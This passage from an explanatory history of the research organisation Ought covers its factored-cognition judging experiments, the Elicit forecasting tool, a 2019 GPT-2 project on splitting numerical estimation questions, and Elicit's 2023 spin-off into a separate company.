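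Adding more judges would not have corrected every error either. In one case, the false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review made their real age clear, but the second expert could not fit these into a short quote. Most judges who read only the quotes will make this mistake, however carefully they think.

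This kind of error comes from splitting up the work, so the main question is whether dividing an argument more finely leads to better verdicts. In Ought's experiments, arguments with an intermediate layer of claims did not clearly do better than those that went straight from quotes to the main claim, even though some judges of the layered arguments had slightly more text to read and the experts had chosen claims that suited the layered form. Ought hoped that much deeper arguments would eventually let people without specialist knowledge check claims about whole collections of books, but it ended the experiments in late 2019 without testing this.

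### Elicit, and whether Ought returned to prediction

Ought turned next to Elicit, at first a tool for judgmental forecasting, in which people use evidence and their own judgment to estimate the probability of future events. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) presents forecasting as a way to test delegating thought to machines. It lists factored cognition among the "yet unproven approaches" that Ought expected to need for machines to do better than people. So Ought had not given up on factored cognition, but experiments on it were no longer the centre of its work.

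Ought also kept its original purpose after the change. When it announced $3.8 million in donations in 2020, it warned about AI systems that optimise for retweets and video views, and hoped to help people find "the answers they'd give if they had more time to think". Evans had made a similar argument for predicting slow judgments. Elicit let forecasters track how their beliefs changed, so it could in principle have supplied early and late probabilities from the same person.

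Ought appears never to have resumed the prediction problem. At the end of 2018 it wasn't actively working on any machine-learning projects. None of the 13 later entries on its *Updates* page announces a return, and the project's own page describes the work in the past tense. The film experiment at least partly met the condition Ought had set in July 2018, because it produced 2,722 judgments in a factored setting, each with a written explanation, and Ought published them. But Ought's report on that experiment includes no model trained to predict those judgments.

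Ought came closest to returning to this work in 2019, when William Saunders led a project on numerical estimation. Its questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, were much like those in the Fermi task. People split each question into parts, and the team trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to do the same. For example, to estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, one divides the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Ought reported that the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, and considered this weak evidence that the approach was promising.

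A low match is hard to interpret because there is often more than one good way to split a question. Someone who used the frog's weight instead of its volume would not match either. The project also had a different target, since the model predicted how a person would start working on a question rather than what they would conclude, and it had no fast judgments to learn from.

The team did study how much data a model needs, a question the earlier project had left open. In some areas of machine learning, each halving of a model's error requires multiplying the data by a roughly constant factor. If the factor is 10, halving the error twice takes 100 times as much data. Saunders's team estimated this factor from small samples of different kinds of estimation question and used the results to choose a format before collecting more data. A similar exercise on the pilot data might have shown Evans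 and colleagues in advance how large the main study had to be.

Elicit later became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought also returned to factored cognition, with a software library and tutorial for splitting tasks among language models instead of people. Using models avoids most of the cost of human participants, but every copy of a model may make the same mistake.

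In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as an independent company. Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit and kept a stake in the company. Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision to sell as independent board members. Most of the staff moved to Elicit, which had raised $9 million. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume its activities if Elicit made enough money for its investors.
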